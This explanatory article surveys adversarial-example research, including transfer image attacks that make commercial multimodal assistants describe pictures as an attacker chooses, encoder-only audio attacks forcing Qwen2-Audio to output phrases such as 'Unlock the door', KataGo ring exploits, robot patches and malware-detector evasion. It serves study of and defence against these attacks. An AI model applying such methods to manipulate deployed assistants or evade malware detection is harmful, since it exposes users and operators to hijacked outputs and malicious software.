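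M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops at each step, crops the target picture less aggressively, and adds two similar pictures as extra targets. These changes and a better choice of encoders raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to the four CLIP encoders raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%.

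These figures aren't comparable with the 66.7% from Jia's study, because Zhao's team used 100 pairs of pictures, a limit of 0.3 and a newer judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. Their results also varied between tests with the same attack and budget, with one table giving 76% for GPT-6 Luna and another 58%. On 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% for GPT-6 Luna.

Smaller budgets made the attack much weaker on most models:

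| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

People can sometimes see alterations made at a budget of 16/255, which most of the headline figures use. When Zhao's team asked people to look for alterations, they spotted 42% of the pictures altered at this budget and 27.4% of those altered at 8/255. In the 16/255 test, they correctly recognised 98% of the unaltered pictures. Someone scrolling past a picture would probably notice less.

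Newer models have not consistently been harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of pictures with GPT-4o, 96% to 100% with GPT-5 and 60% with GPT-6 Astra. With Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 67% for Claude 3.7 to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older and newer tests used different judges, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not why the rate fell for one company's models and rose for another's.

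Reasoning before answering didn't help much either. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, gave the attacker's description 98% of the time. In some cases it identified an area as suspicious but still gave an answer close to the attacker's.

None of the three studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Results differ so much between versions from the same company that the figures for earlier models are a poor basis for predicting how these three models would do.

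### Choosing where to change the picture

VISTA, an attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, concentrates its changes on the parts of a picture that most affect an assistant's description. To find these parts, it covers small areas with grey squares and asks a multimodal model about the result. If covering an area changes the answers a lot, the attack allows larger changes there. It then computes the changes using gradients from eight public encoders.

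The attacker can put the questions to a public model and never query the target. With Qwen3-VL answering, VISTA succeeded on 93% of pictures against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Putting the questions to the target instead took 121 queries per picture and raised these rates by only four to six percentage points. Refusing or limiting queries would therefore do very little to protect an assistant from this attack.

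VISTA's advantage over older attacks is less certain. On GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the version without queries was no better than the best older attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, its success rate was 64%, compared with 9% for M-Attack and 20% for FOA-Attack, the predecessor of the attack by Jia's team. But Jia's study reports 42.5% and 47.4% for the same two attacks on the same model, despite using a stricter definition of success, which can only lower the rates. Something else must differ between the studies, possibly the encoders, because Jia's team ran the older attacks with its own set of five. The low figures in the VISTA study may therefore reflect weak versions of the older attacks more than any special resistance in Claude.

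At the stricter limit of 0.5, the attack by Jia's team also did better than VISTA on the two models both studies tested. It reached 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while VISTA reached 59% and 31% even with queries. The studies used different samples of pictures, but that alone probably doesn't explain the large difference on Claude.

### Cleaning up the picture first

A company could try to remove the alterations before passing the picture to its assistant. Jia's team tested six such defences on 100 pairs of pictures and averaged the results over six commercial models. Saving the picture as a JPEG at a quality setting of 75 reduced the attack's success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. Replacing each colour value with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%, and DISCO, a network that reconstructs a clean version of the picture, to 58.7%.

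DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and uses an image generator to remove it, did better in the tests by Zhao's team. At the stronger of two settings, it reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate to between 6% and 8% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. At the weaker setting, the attack still worked 72% of the time on GPT-4o. The stronger setting comes close to redrawing the picture, which could remove details the user wants to ask about.

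Neither team adapted its attack to these defences, so even the low figures may overstate the protection.

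## Are speech, game-playing, malware, graph and scientific models affected?

Researchers have found adversarial examples in all of these fields. The fields differ mainly in what an attacker may change: a sound wave, a game screen, a series of legal moves, a working program, a link in a network or a weather measurement. An attacker can slightly alter a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as any phrase the attacker chooses, but the altered recording seldom fools a different recogniser. In the board game Go, people have learned to beat superhuman programs with a strategy that an attacking program discovered.

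### Choosing what a recording says

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. An attacker with a speech recogniser's parameters can compute a gradient for each number, as with the pixels of a picture. The output is more complicated than an image classifier's, because it is a whole sentence instead of one label. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, divides the recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a blank symbol (–). It then merges adjacent repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "a a b – – b" becomes "abb".

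Many frame-by-frame spellings produce the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is a sum over all of them. The training loss, called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), is

−log Σ p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · p_N(π_N),

where the sum runs over every spelling π that reduces to the phrase, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of its i-th symbol in frame i.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, turned this loss into a white-box attack. For a recording x and a wanted phrase t, they minimised

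‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t),

with a limit on the loudness of the added sound δ. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit and continued. They measured loudness in decibels by comparing the peak of the added sound with the peak of the recording. On this scale, −20 dB means a tenth of the height and −40 dB a hundredth.

They picked ten wrong phrases at random for each of 100 recordings, and the attack made DeepSpeech output the exact phrase every time. The table also includes their other experiments.

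| Goal | Average loudness of the added sound | Peak compared with the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Turn speech into a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a better loss but a simpler decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Produce 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
| Turn classical music into a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Make speech transcribe as silence | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

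Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Silence is the easiest target because the attacker only has to suppress sounds, not create new ones.

A single gradient step, which is enough to fool many image classifiers, could spoil a transcription but couldn't produce a chosen phrase. The conversion from sound to frequencies and the network's many repeated steps make the loss too curved for that. Slight random noise also broke the examples. Making them survive it required about 10 dB more added sound, and making them survive MP3 compression required about 15 dB more. None worked when played through a loudspeaker to a microphone. Yao Qin and colleagues tackled that problem in 2019 by averaging the attack over different room acoustics, and they hid the added sound beneath louder parts of the speech.

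### Why targeted speech examples seldom transfer

Adversarial audio made on a surrogate model may not work on a commercial voice assistant whose parameters the attacker lacks. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (automatic speech recognition systems), tested transfer between models under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. They trained copies of DeepSpeech with the same data, architecture and settings, varying only the random seed that sets the starting parameters. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 17,243 examples with target phrases such as "open the door". None produced its target phrase on another copy, even among that copy's ten most likely transcriptions.

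Using the same seed didn't help, because graphics processors introduce small random differences during training. A PGD attack produced another 239,968 examples, and none of those transferred either.

Adversarial examples transferred only when the target transcription was very easy to reach. Abdullah and colleagues first used the recogniser's second choice as the target. For a recording heard as "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With these targets, 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. With the third choice as the target, the rates were 3.0% and 31%.

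One reason is that every part of a phrase has to transfer, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to change only one label. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) gives the example of turning "old" into "end", which fails if even one sound stays on the wrong side of the target's decision boundary. If each of 15 characters had an 80% chance of transferring, independently of the others, the whole phrase would transfer only 3.5% of the time.

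Some attacks avoid this problem by exploiting the step before the neural network. Many speech recognisers first use hand-written formulas to reduce the sound to a few frequency features. An attacker can change parts of the sound that these formulas discard, which makes a command hard for a person to understand but leaves the features almost the same. Abdullah and colleagues note that these attacks do transfer between models, because they depend much less on the particular model.

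### Newer recognisers share more weaknesses

The failure to transfer depended on how the recognisers were trained. Many newer ones begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording. They then train on a smaller transcribed set. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (*Watch What You Pretrain For*, 2022) made targeted examples for 85 recordings using two such models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and a third model to decide when to stop. The added sound had a thousandth of the energy of the speech. They then tested the examples on 12 other recognisers.

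| Target models | Number | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, similar pretraining data | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, other pretraining data | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

These percentages count words, so a targeted rate of 50% can mean that half the words in each phrase matched. Abdullah's team counted only complete phrases, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. But the rows all use the same measure, so this doesn't affect the gap between them. In further tests on versions of Wav2Vec2, Olivier and colleagues found that the attack transferred well only when both the surrogate and the target had self-supervised pretraining. They attribute this to different models learning similar features during such pretraining.

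To attack live speech, the attacker also has to play the interfering sound before hearing the words it will cover. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built a system that listens for one to four seconds, transcribes the speech, uses Llama 3 to predict the next words, and generates three seconds of interfering sound with a hundredth of the speech's energy. They trained the generator using Wav2Vec2's parameters. The attack is untargeted, and they measured it by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken.

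The error rate rose from 2% to 36% at best, about three times the rate for the previous best live attack. That result assumes the sound is ready instantly, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average. With delays of half a second or one second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%. Guessing the coming words may also matter less than the title suggests, since giving the generator the recogniser's own transcript of those words usually made the attack weaker.

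Xie and colleagues report that their attack beat PGD, even though PGD had the whole recording and the correct transcript. This suggests that the PGD attack was weak, as when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. All the tests added the sound digitally instead of playing it in a room.

The examples raised HuBERT's error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%, but they barely affected Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, which uses a different design and learned from 680,000 hours of labelled audio. Whisper's resistance to these examples doesn't make it robust to an attacker who has its parameters. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an assistant that combines a Whisper encoder with a language model, using only the encoder's gradients.

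Ziv and colleagues' attack creates one reusable sound for each target phrase. It adjusts the sound until the encoder's features for any recording point, frame by frame, in nearly the same direction as those for the target phrase. No value in the sound exceeds 0.02. They trained the attack on one collection of speech and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three others. They counted only exact matches, but allowed variant spellings of "Qwen".

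| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Read speech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise within the same limit never produced any of the phrases. A company that builds a secret language model on a public audio encoder therefore gives attackers much of what they need. In the similar image attacks on commercial assistants, the attackers had to guess which encoders were similar to the target's, while Ziv's team had the exact encoder. The team tested only one assistant.

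### Changing what a game-playing model sees

Some models choose actions instead of labels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. They used FGSM to make the network's preferred action less likely, across four games and three training methods. When the attacker knew the network's parameters, an L∞ budget of only 0.001 was often enough to cut the network's score by half or more. Networks trained with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, were the most vulnerable. The attack also worked without the target's parameters, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

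A change of 0.001 is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers just before they enter the network. Anyone with that much control could probably interfere with the game more directly.

### Opponents that win by odd behaviour

A player in a two-player game can change what its opponent sees by moving. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues used this to attack simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers trained a new blocker against a fixed runner without using the runner's parameters. The blocker learned to fall over and writhe on the ground instead of blocking. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner, the runner won almost every time, so the blocker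 had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically getting in the way.

Those robots weren't very good at their games, so a stronger player might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Its search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and more search makes KataGo stronger.

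The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't use its parameters or gradients. They trained their own program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the program learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way it did. The attackers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as their program improved.

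Wang and colleagues' first successful program tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game too early under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training against this protected version produced a more serious attack. The new program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows the results against the original KataGo, without the extra passing rule.

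| Search steps KataGo used per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 steps per move. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacking program needed about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It is very good at exploiting this one mistake, but it loses to human amateurs and isn't a better Go player than KataGo.

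The program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates understate how widely the weakness is shared, because even against them the attacker kept predicting KataGo's replies. A person can adapt more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the recorded games and used the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai with the same strategy.

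These games share the central feature of adversarial examples, which is that the model gives a confident wrong answer where the correct one is clear to people. They don't fit the usual definition with a small ε, because there is no original position to stay close to and the attacker may play any legal move.

### Trying to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, which alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the mistake came from the way convolutional networks combine nearby points on the board. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, giving them the same kind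 of access as before.

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
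| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, although the training made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 steps, and each round of training worked well against the attacker it was designed for. But slightly different rings, which a person would handle in the same way, still fooled the program.

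The vision transformer also failed, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, but finding attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

Strong average play was not enough to make Go programs robust to attack, even though Go should have favoured defenders. The programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and robustness needn't lower ordinary performance.

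### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control a robot using a camera picture and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, represents each movement with seven numbers for position, rotation and the gripper. It chooses each number from 256 possible values, so each movement is a series of classifications that an attacker can target with ordinary gradient-based methods.

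In a study presented in 2025, Taowen Wang and colleagues placed a small colourful patch in view of a robot's camera. They used the model's parameters to design patches that either disrupted the robot's movements or pushed them in a chosen direction. The patches cut the success rate by up to 100% in simulated tasks, and the team also tested printed patches with a physical robot. Errors can build up because a wrong movement changes the next camera image and may leave the arm in a position absent from the training data. However, the patch is easy to see, and the attacker needs to get it into the robot's workspace.

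### Files that must run and rows that must make sense

Malware must still do its harm after an attacker modifies it to evade detection. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) stress this difference from images in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, since an attacker can change any pixel and still have a valid picture. Changing an arbitrary byte in a program may stop it from running. Attackers therefore make only changes that don't affect what the program does, as in the early PDF attack that could only add content.

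Many malware detectors summarise a file as a list of features, such as which system functions it calls, instead of reading it directly. Following the gradient may mean removing a feature the program depends on, or producing a combination of features that no real file could have. In 2020, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program's behaviour must stay the same, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any cleaning the detector does first. Changing the file can also alter other features, and the attack has to allow for these side effects.

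Pierazzi's team met the conditions for Android apps, using full knowledge of the DREBIN detector. They produced an undetected version of every malicious app that their software could process, usually in under two minutes. A version of DREBIN designed to resist evasion also failed, though evading it took larger changes.

Both white-box and black-box attacks have evaded Windows malware detectors. Bojan Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Using its gradients, they got up to 60% of malicious files past it while changing less than 1% of the bytes. Aryal and colleagues describe a black-box attack by Hyrum Anderson's team that learned by trial and error which harmless changes helped files evade detection. The attack got some files past detectors built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients. These studies measured evasion of a single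 model, but a commercial antivirus product may also watch what a program does when it runs, so the rates don't show how often an attack would succeed against a complete product.

Tabular data has similar restrictions. In a loan application, the applicant can't change their age, the number of past loans has to be a whole number, and the monthly payment has to agree with the amount, interest rate and term. An ordinary PGD attack breaks these rules, and discarding the impossible rows leaves few successful adversarial examples. That can make a model look robust when the attack is badly suited to the data.

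In 2024, Thibault Simonetto, Salah Ghamizi and Maxime Cordy showed how misleading this can be. They designed a gradient attack that corrects rule violations as it goes and adjusts its own step size. In some cases, it lowered a model's accuracy by 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks. A small change is also harder to define for tables than for pictures, since one unit means something very different for a person's age than for their income in dollars.

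### Changing a few links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. A graph neural network can predict a paper's subject by combining the paper's words with those of the papers it links to. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one paper by altering its links, even if its text stays the same.

Daniel Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Stephan Günnemann published the best-known attack of this kind in 2018. It could add or remove links and words, but the total number of changes couldn't exceed the targeted paper's number of links plus two. It also had to keep the overall pattern of links realistic and avoid combining words that don't normally appear together. The attackers knew the graph and some of the labels but not the target model's parameters, so they used a simplified surrogate model to choose the changes.

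On the Cora-ML citation graph, the target network classified 90% of the chosen papers correctly before the attack and 1% afterwards. Adding random links to papers on other subjects lowered accuracy only to 61%. When the attackers could change only neighbouring papers, the network classified 67% of the chosen papers correctly.

The budget can be large for a paper with few links. It allows four changes for a paper with two citations, enough for false links to outnumber the real ones. A person who saw only the altered links might also assign the wrong subject, though reading the paper's words would help. The network in this experiment also trained on the altered graph, so the attack is partly poisoning by NIST's definitions. The attackers found changes made before training more relevant, because such networks often learn from the same graph they make predictions on.

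### Weather forecasts and protein structures

A learned weather model predicts how the atmosphere will develop from an estimate of its current state. In 2025, Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck attacked GenCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, by altering that estimate. They used the model's own calculations to choose the changes. Altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, by amounts that looked like ordinary noise, produced false hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain in the forecasts. The researchers compare this to tampering with the data from one satellite.

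Small differences in the real atmosphere can also grow into large ones, so a changed forecast isn't necessarily an error. The clearest test would be to run the altered measurements through a conventional physics-based model as well. If only the learned model predicts a hurricane, the fault probably lies with that model. An attacker would also have to get the false measurements past the checks weather agencies run when they combine data from many sources.

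Protein-structure models predict the shape a sequence of amino acids will fold into. In 2021, Susmit Jha and colleagues attacked RoseTTAFold by replacing a few amino acids with chemically similar ones, which seldom changes a protein's shape much. For some proteins, the predicted structure moved by as much as 28 ångströms on average across its atoms, about seven times the 4-ångström distance between neighbouring amino acids in a chain.

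Newer models can make the opposite mistake. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill reported in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and three similar models often still placed a small molecule in its usual position on a protein after the researchers had replaced the amino acids that hold it there. The prediction stayed the same although the correct answer had probably changed, as in the invariance-based examples on handwritten digits. The researchers didn't need access to the models' parameters and chose the changes by hand, using basic chemistry. Neither protein study made the altered proteins in a laboratory to establish the correct answers.

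The evidence is thinnest for weather and protein models, where the correct answer is uncertain after the input is changed, and for robots outside simulation. It is also limited for audio-language models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of peer-reviewed work, counted 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities with detailed results. Of these, 58 involved images or video and only nine involved audio.

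## Are some model classes less vulnerable than others?

Researchers have found adversarial examples for every class of model they have attacked with a suitable method. Some classes withstand larger changes to the input than others, but most claimed advantages shrank or disappeared once researchers trained the models being compared in the same way or improved the attack. Nearest-neighbour classifiers keep an advantage on simple images of digits. Classifiers built from diffusion models have a promising advantage, but it has had little testing. People are much harder to fool than ordinary image classifiers, although nobody can attack a brain as thoroughly as a neural network.

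### Attacking a model without a gradient

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4. A small change to the input either leaves every result the same, so the output doesn't change, or flips a result and makes the output jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and useless to an attacker.

For a single decision tree, an attacker can compute the exact size of the smallest change that produces a wrong label, in time proportional to the size of the tree. Each leaf (an end point of the tree, which gives the label) receives only inputs whose values fall within certain ranges, so it corresponds to a box in the space of inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, measure the distance from the input to every box with a wrong label and take the shortest. Suppose a spam filter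 accepts messages with a link score of at most 0.3 and a capital-letter score of at most 0.5. A spam message scoring 0.35 and 0.7 needs changes of 0.05 and 0.2 to reach that box, so its L∞ distance, the largest change to any one score, is 0.2.

Random forests and boosted trees add up the scores of many trees, which makes it much harder to find the smallest change to an input that flips the classification. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. They still solved many practical cases by rewriting the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A variable represents the answer to each question in the trees. Constraints rule out contradictory answers, select one leaf per tree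 and force the total score to change sign. The solver then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the constraints.

This can take minutes or even an hour per input. A label-only attack by Minhao Cheng and colleagues is faster. The label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but the distance from the input to the boundary usually varies smoothly with direction. The attack measures that distance by binary search and adjusts the direction to shorten it.

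Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on ordinary boosted trees. The table gives the average L∞ size of the smallest change each method found, on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Data | Label-only attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 0.221 | 0.210 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.152 | 0.057 |
| All ten handwritten digits | 0.070 | 0.011 |
| Spam web pages | 0.027 | 0.00076 |

On all ten digits, the attack suggests that fooling the trees takes a change of about 18 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, when fewer than three are enough. (The exact figure for that row averages only 50 images, and the attack's averages 500.)

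A weak attack can also understate an improvement. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained trees to choose splits that still work well if an attacker moves the training examples slightly. Measured by the label-only attack, this made the digit model about five times as hard to fool, but the exact minimum change needed to fool it rose from 0.011 to 0.264, a factor of 24.

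### Trees against linear models and support vector machines

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s. They tested boosted trees, a random forest, two linear models, a small neural network, a combination of many linear classifiers, and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which scores an image by its similarity to stored training examples. The linear models misclassified 1.5% of test images, and the others misclassified between 0.20% and 0.25%. The team then took 100 images that all seven models had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it.

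For a linear model with score s(x) and weights w₁ to wₙ, the calculation behind the fast gradient sign method gives the exact size of the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary:

|s(x)| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

provided that no value leaves the allowed range. With a score of 2 and absolute weights that add up to 40, the smallest change is 0.05.

Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree models were the easiest to fool by all four measures (L0, L1, L2 and L∞), while the support vector machine seemed the hardest. They had exact results for the trees and linear models but only a gradient attack for the support vector machine and the neural network. The trees' low ranking is well supported, since they did worse even than the linear models, but the support vector machine could have ranked highest partly because the attack on it was weaker.

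Training the boosted trees on adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels made them the hardest model to fool by number of pixels changed. It also made them easier to fool by the other three measures.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the closest training image, or the most common label among the k closest. Researchers had theoretical reasons to expect such classifiers to be robust. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes an argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that the region around each training image extends far in directions in which real images don't vary, and many researchers think adversarial examples exploit those directions.

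This classifier has no useful gradient either, so Papernot and colleagues replaced the label of the single nearest image with a weighted average of all the training labels, where the weights fall smoothly with distance from the input. The attacker then uses the gradient of this smoothed version.

With k = 1, an exact solution exists. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, take each training image xⱼ from a wrong class and find the smallest change that brings the input closer to xⱼ than to any image of the correct class:

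minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to ‖x + δ − xⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖x + δ − xᵢ‖₂ for every correct-class image xᵢ.

Squaring both sides of each condition cancels the δ² terms and makes it linear, so standard methods can solve the problem efficiently. There are about 54,000 such problems for each handwritten digit, but simple bounds rule out nearly all of them, leaving an average of 2.5 to solve. The exact average L2 distance was 1.49, compared with 1.62 for the smoothed attack and 1.85 for moving in a straight line towards a nearby image of another class.

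They also compared the classifier with an ordinary convolutional network, using an L∞ budget of 0.1.

| Data | Model | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 1.07% | 81.68% |
| Handwritten digits | Nearest neighbour | 3.41% | 27.06% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Convolutional network | 9.36% | 81.85% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Nearest neighbour | 23.47% | 78.25% |

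The advantage of nearest neighbours over the network on digits is real, because the nearest-neighbour error is exact and a better attack could only raise the network's error. The advantage almost disappears on clothing. Wang and colleagues expect nearest neighbours to be too inaccurate on unaltered colour photographs for a useful comparison.

Combining nearest neighbours with a neural network seemed a way to keep both accuracy and robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, tested this with an improved version of their earlier attack. The attack moves an image towards nearby training images of a wrong class and away from those of the correct class, updating its choice of training images as it goes. The table gives the average L2 change for handwritten digits.

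| What the classifier compares | Earlier attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with k = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| One layer of a network's features | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Features combined from several layers | 2.01 | 1.26 |

For comparison, the Carlini and Wagner attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool an ordinary network and 2.83 to fool an adversarially trained one. Plain nearest neighbours therefore looked more robust than the adversarially trained network under the earlier attack, but less robust under the improved one. The last combination in the table was slightly easier to fool than the ordinary network alone.

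### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Early studies that reported vision transformers to be more robust than convolutional networks often compared models that had been trained differently, and some compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with 86 million. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

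With a tiny L∞ budget of 0.001, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both had 0%.

Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained both models. The transformer was ahead again, but replacing ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with GELU closed the gap. ReLU, which convolutional networks commonly use, sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. GELU, which transformers usually use, is a smooth curve of similar shape.

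| Adversarially trained model | Activation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

The same happened with an attack that covers up to 10% of the picture with four textured patches. Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. The transformer's training had included CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and so trains the model on pictures with foreign patches. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and adding another set of random alterations raised it to 52.4%.

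Transfer tests can mislead when used to compare the vulnerability of model classes. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, vision transformers resisted examples made on ResNet-50 better than convolutional networks did, but ResNet-50 is itself convolutional. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, also tested transfer from transformers. One-step examples made on a small vision transformer left a larger one with 54.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 81.7%. Low transfer rates therefore partly reflect differences between the target and the surrogate.

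### State-space models

State-space models are a newer alternative to transformers. They read the input as a sequence and keep a running summary of it, called the hidden state. In the simplest form,

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ and yₜ = C·hₜ,

where xₜ is the current piece of input, hₜ is the hidden state, yₜ is the output, and A, B and C are learned. The popular Mamba design also lets the input affect how the state changes.

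*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) concluded that VMamba, a version of Mamba for images, was more robust than transformers, but that this advantage scaled poorly with model size. Malik and colleagues got similar results with FGSM. The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255. ViT and Swin are transformers, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and MambaVision mixes Mamba and transformer layers.

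| Family | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 2.3% | 11.0% | 24.2% |
| Swin | 28.9% | 48.0% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 36.4% | 49.1% | 51.3% |
| VMamba | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| MambaVision | 46.2% | 53.4% | 52.7% |

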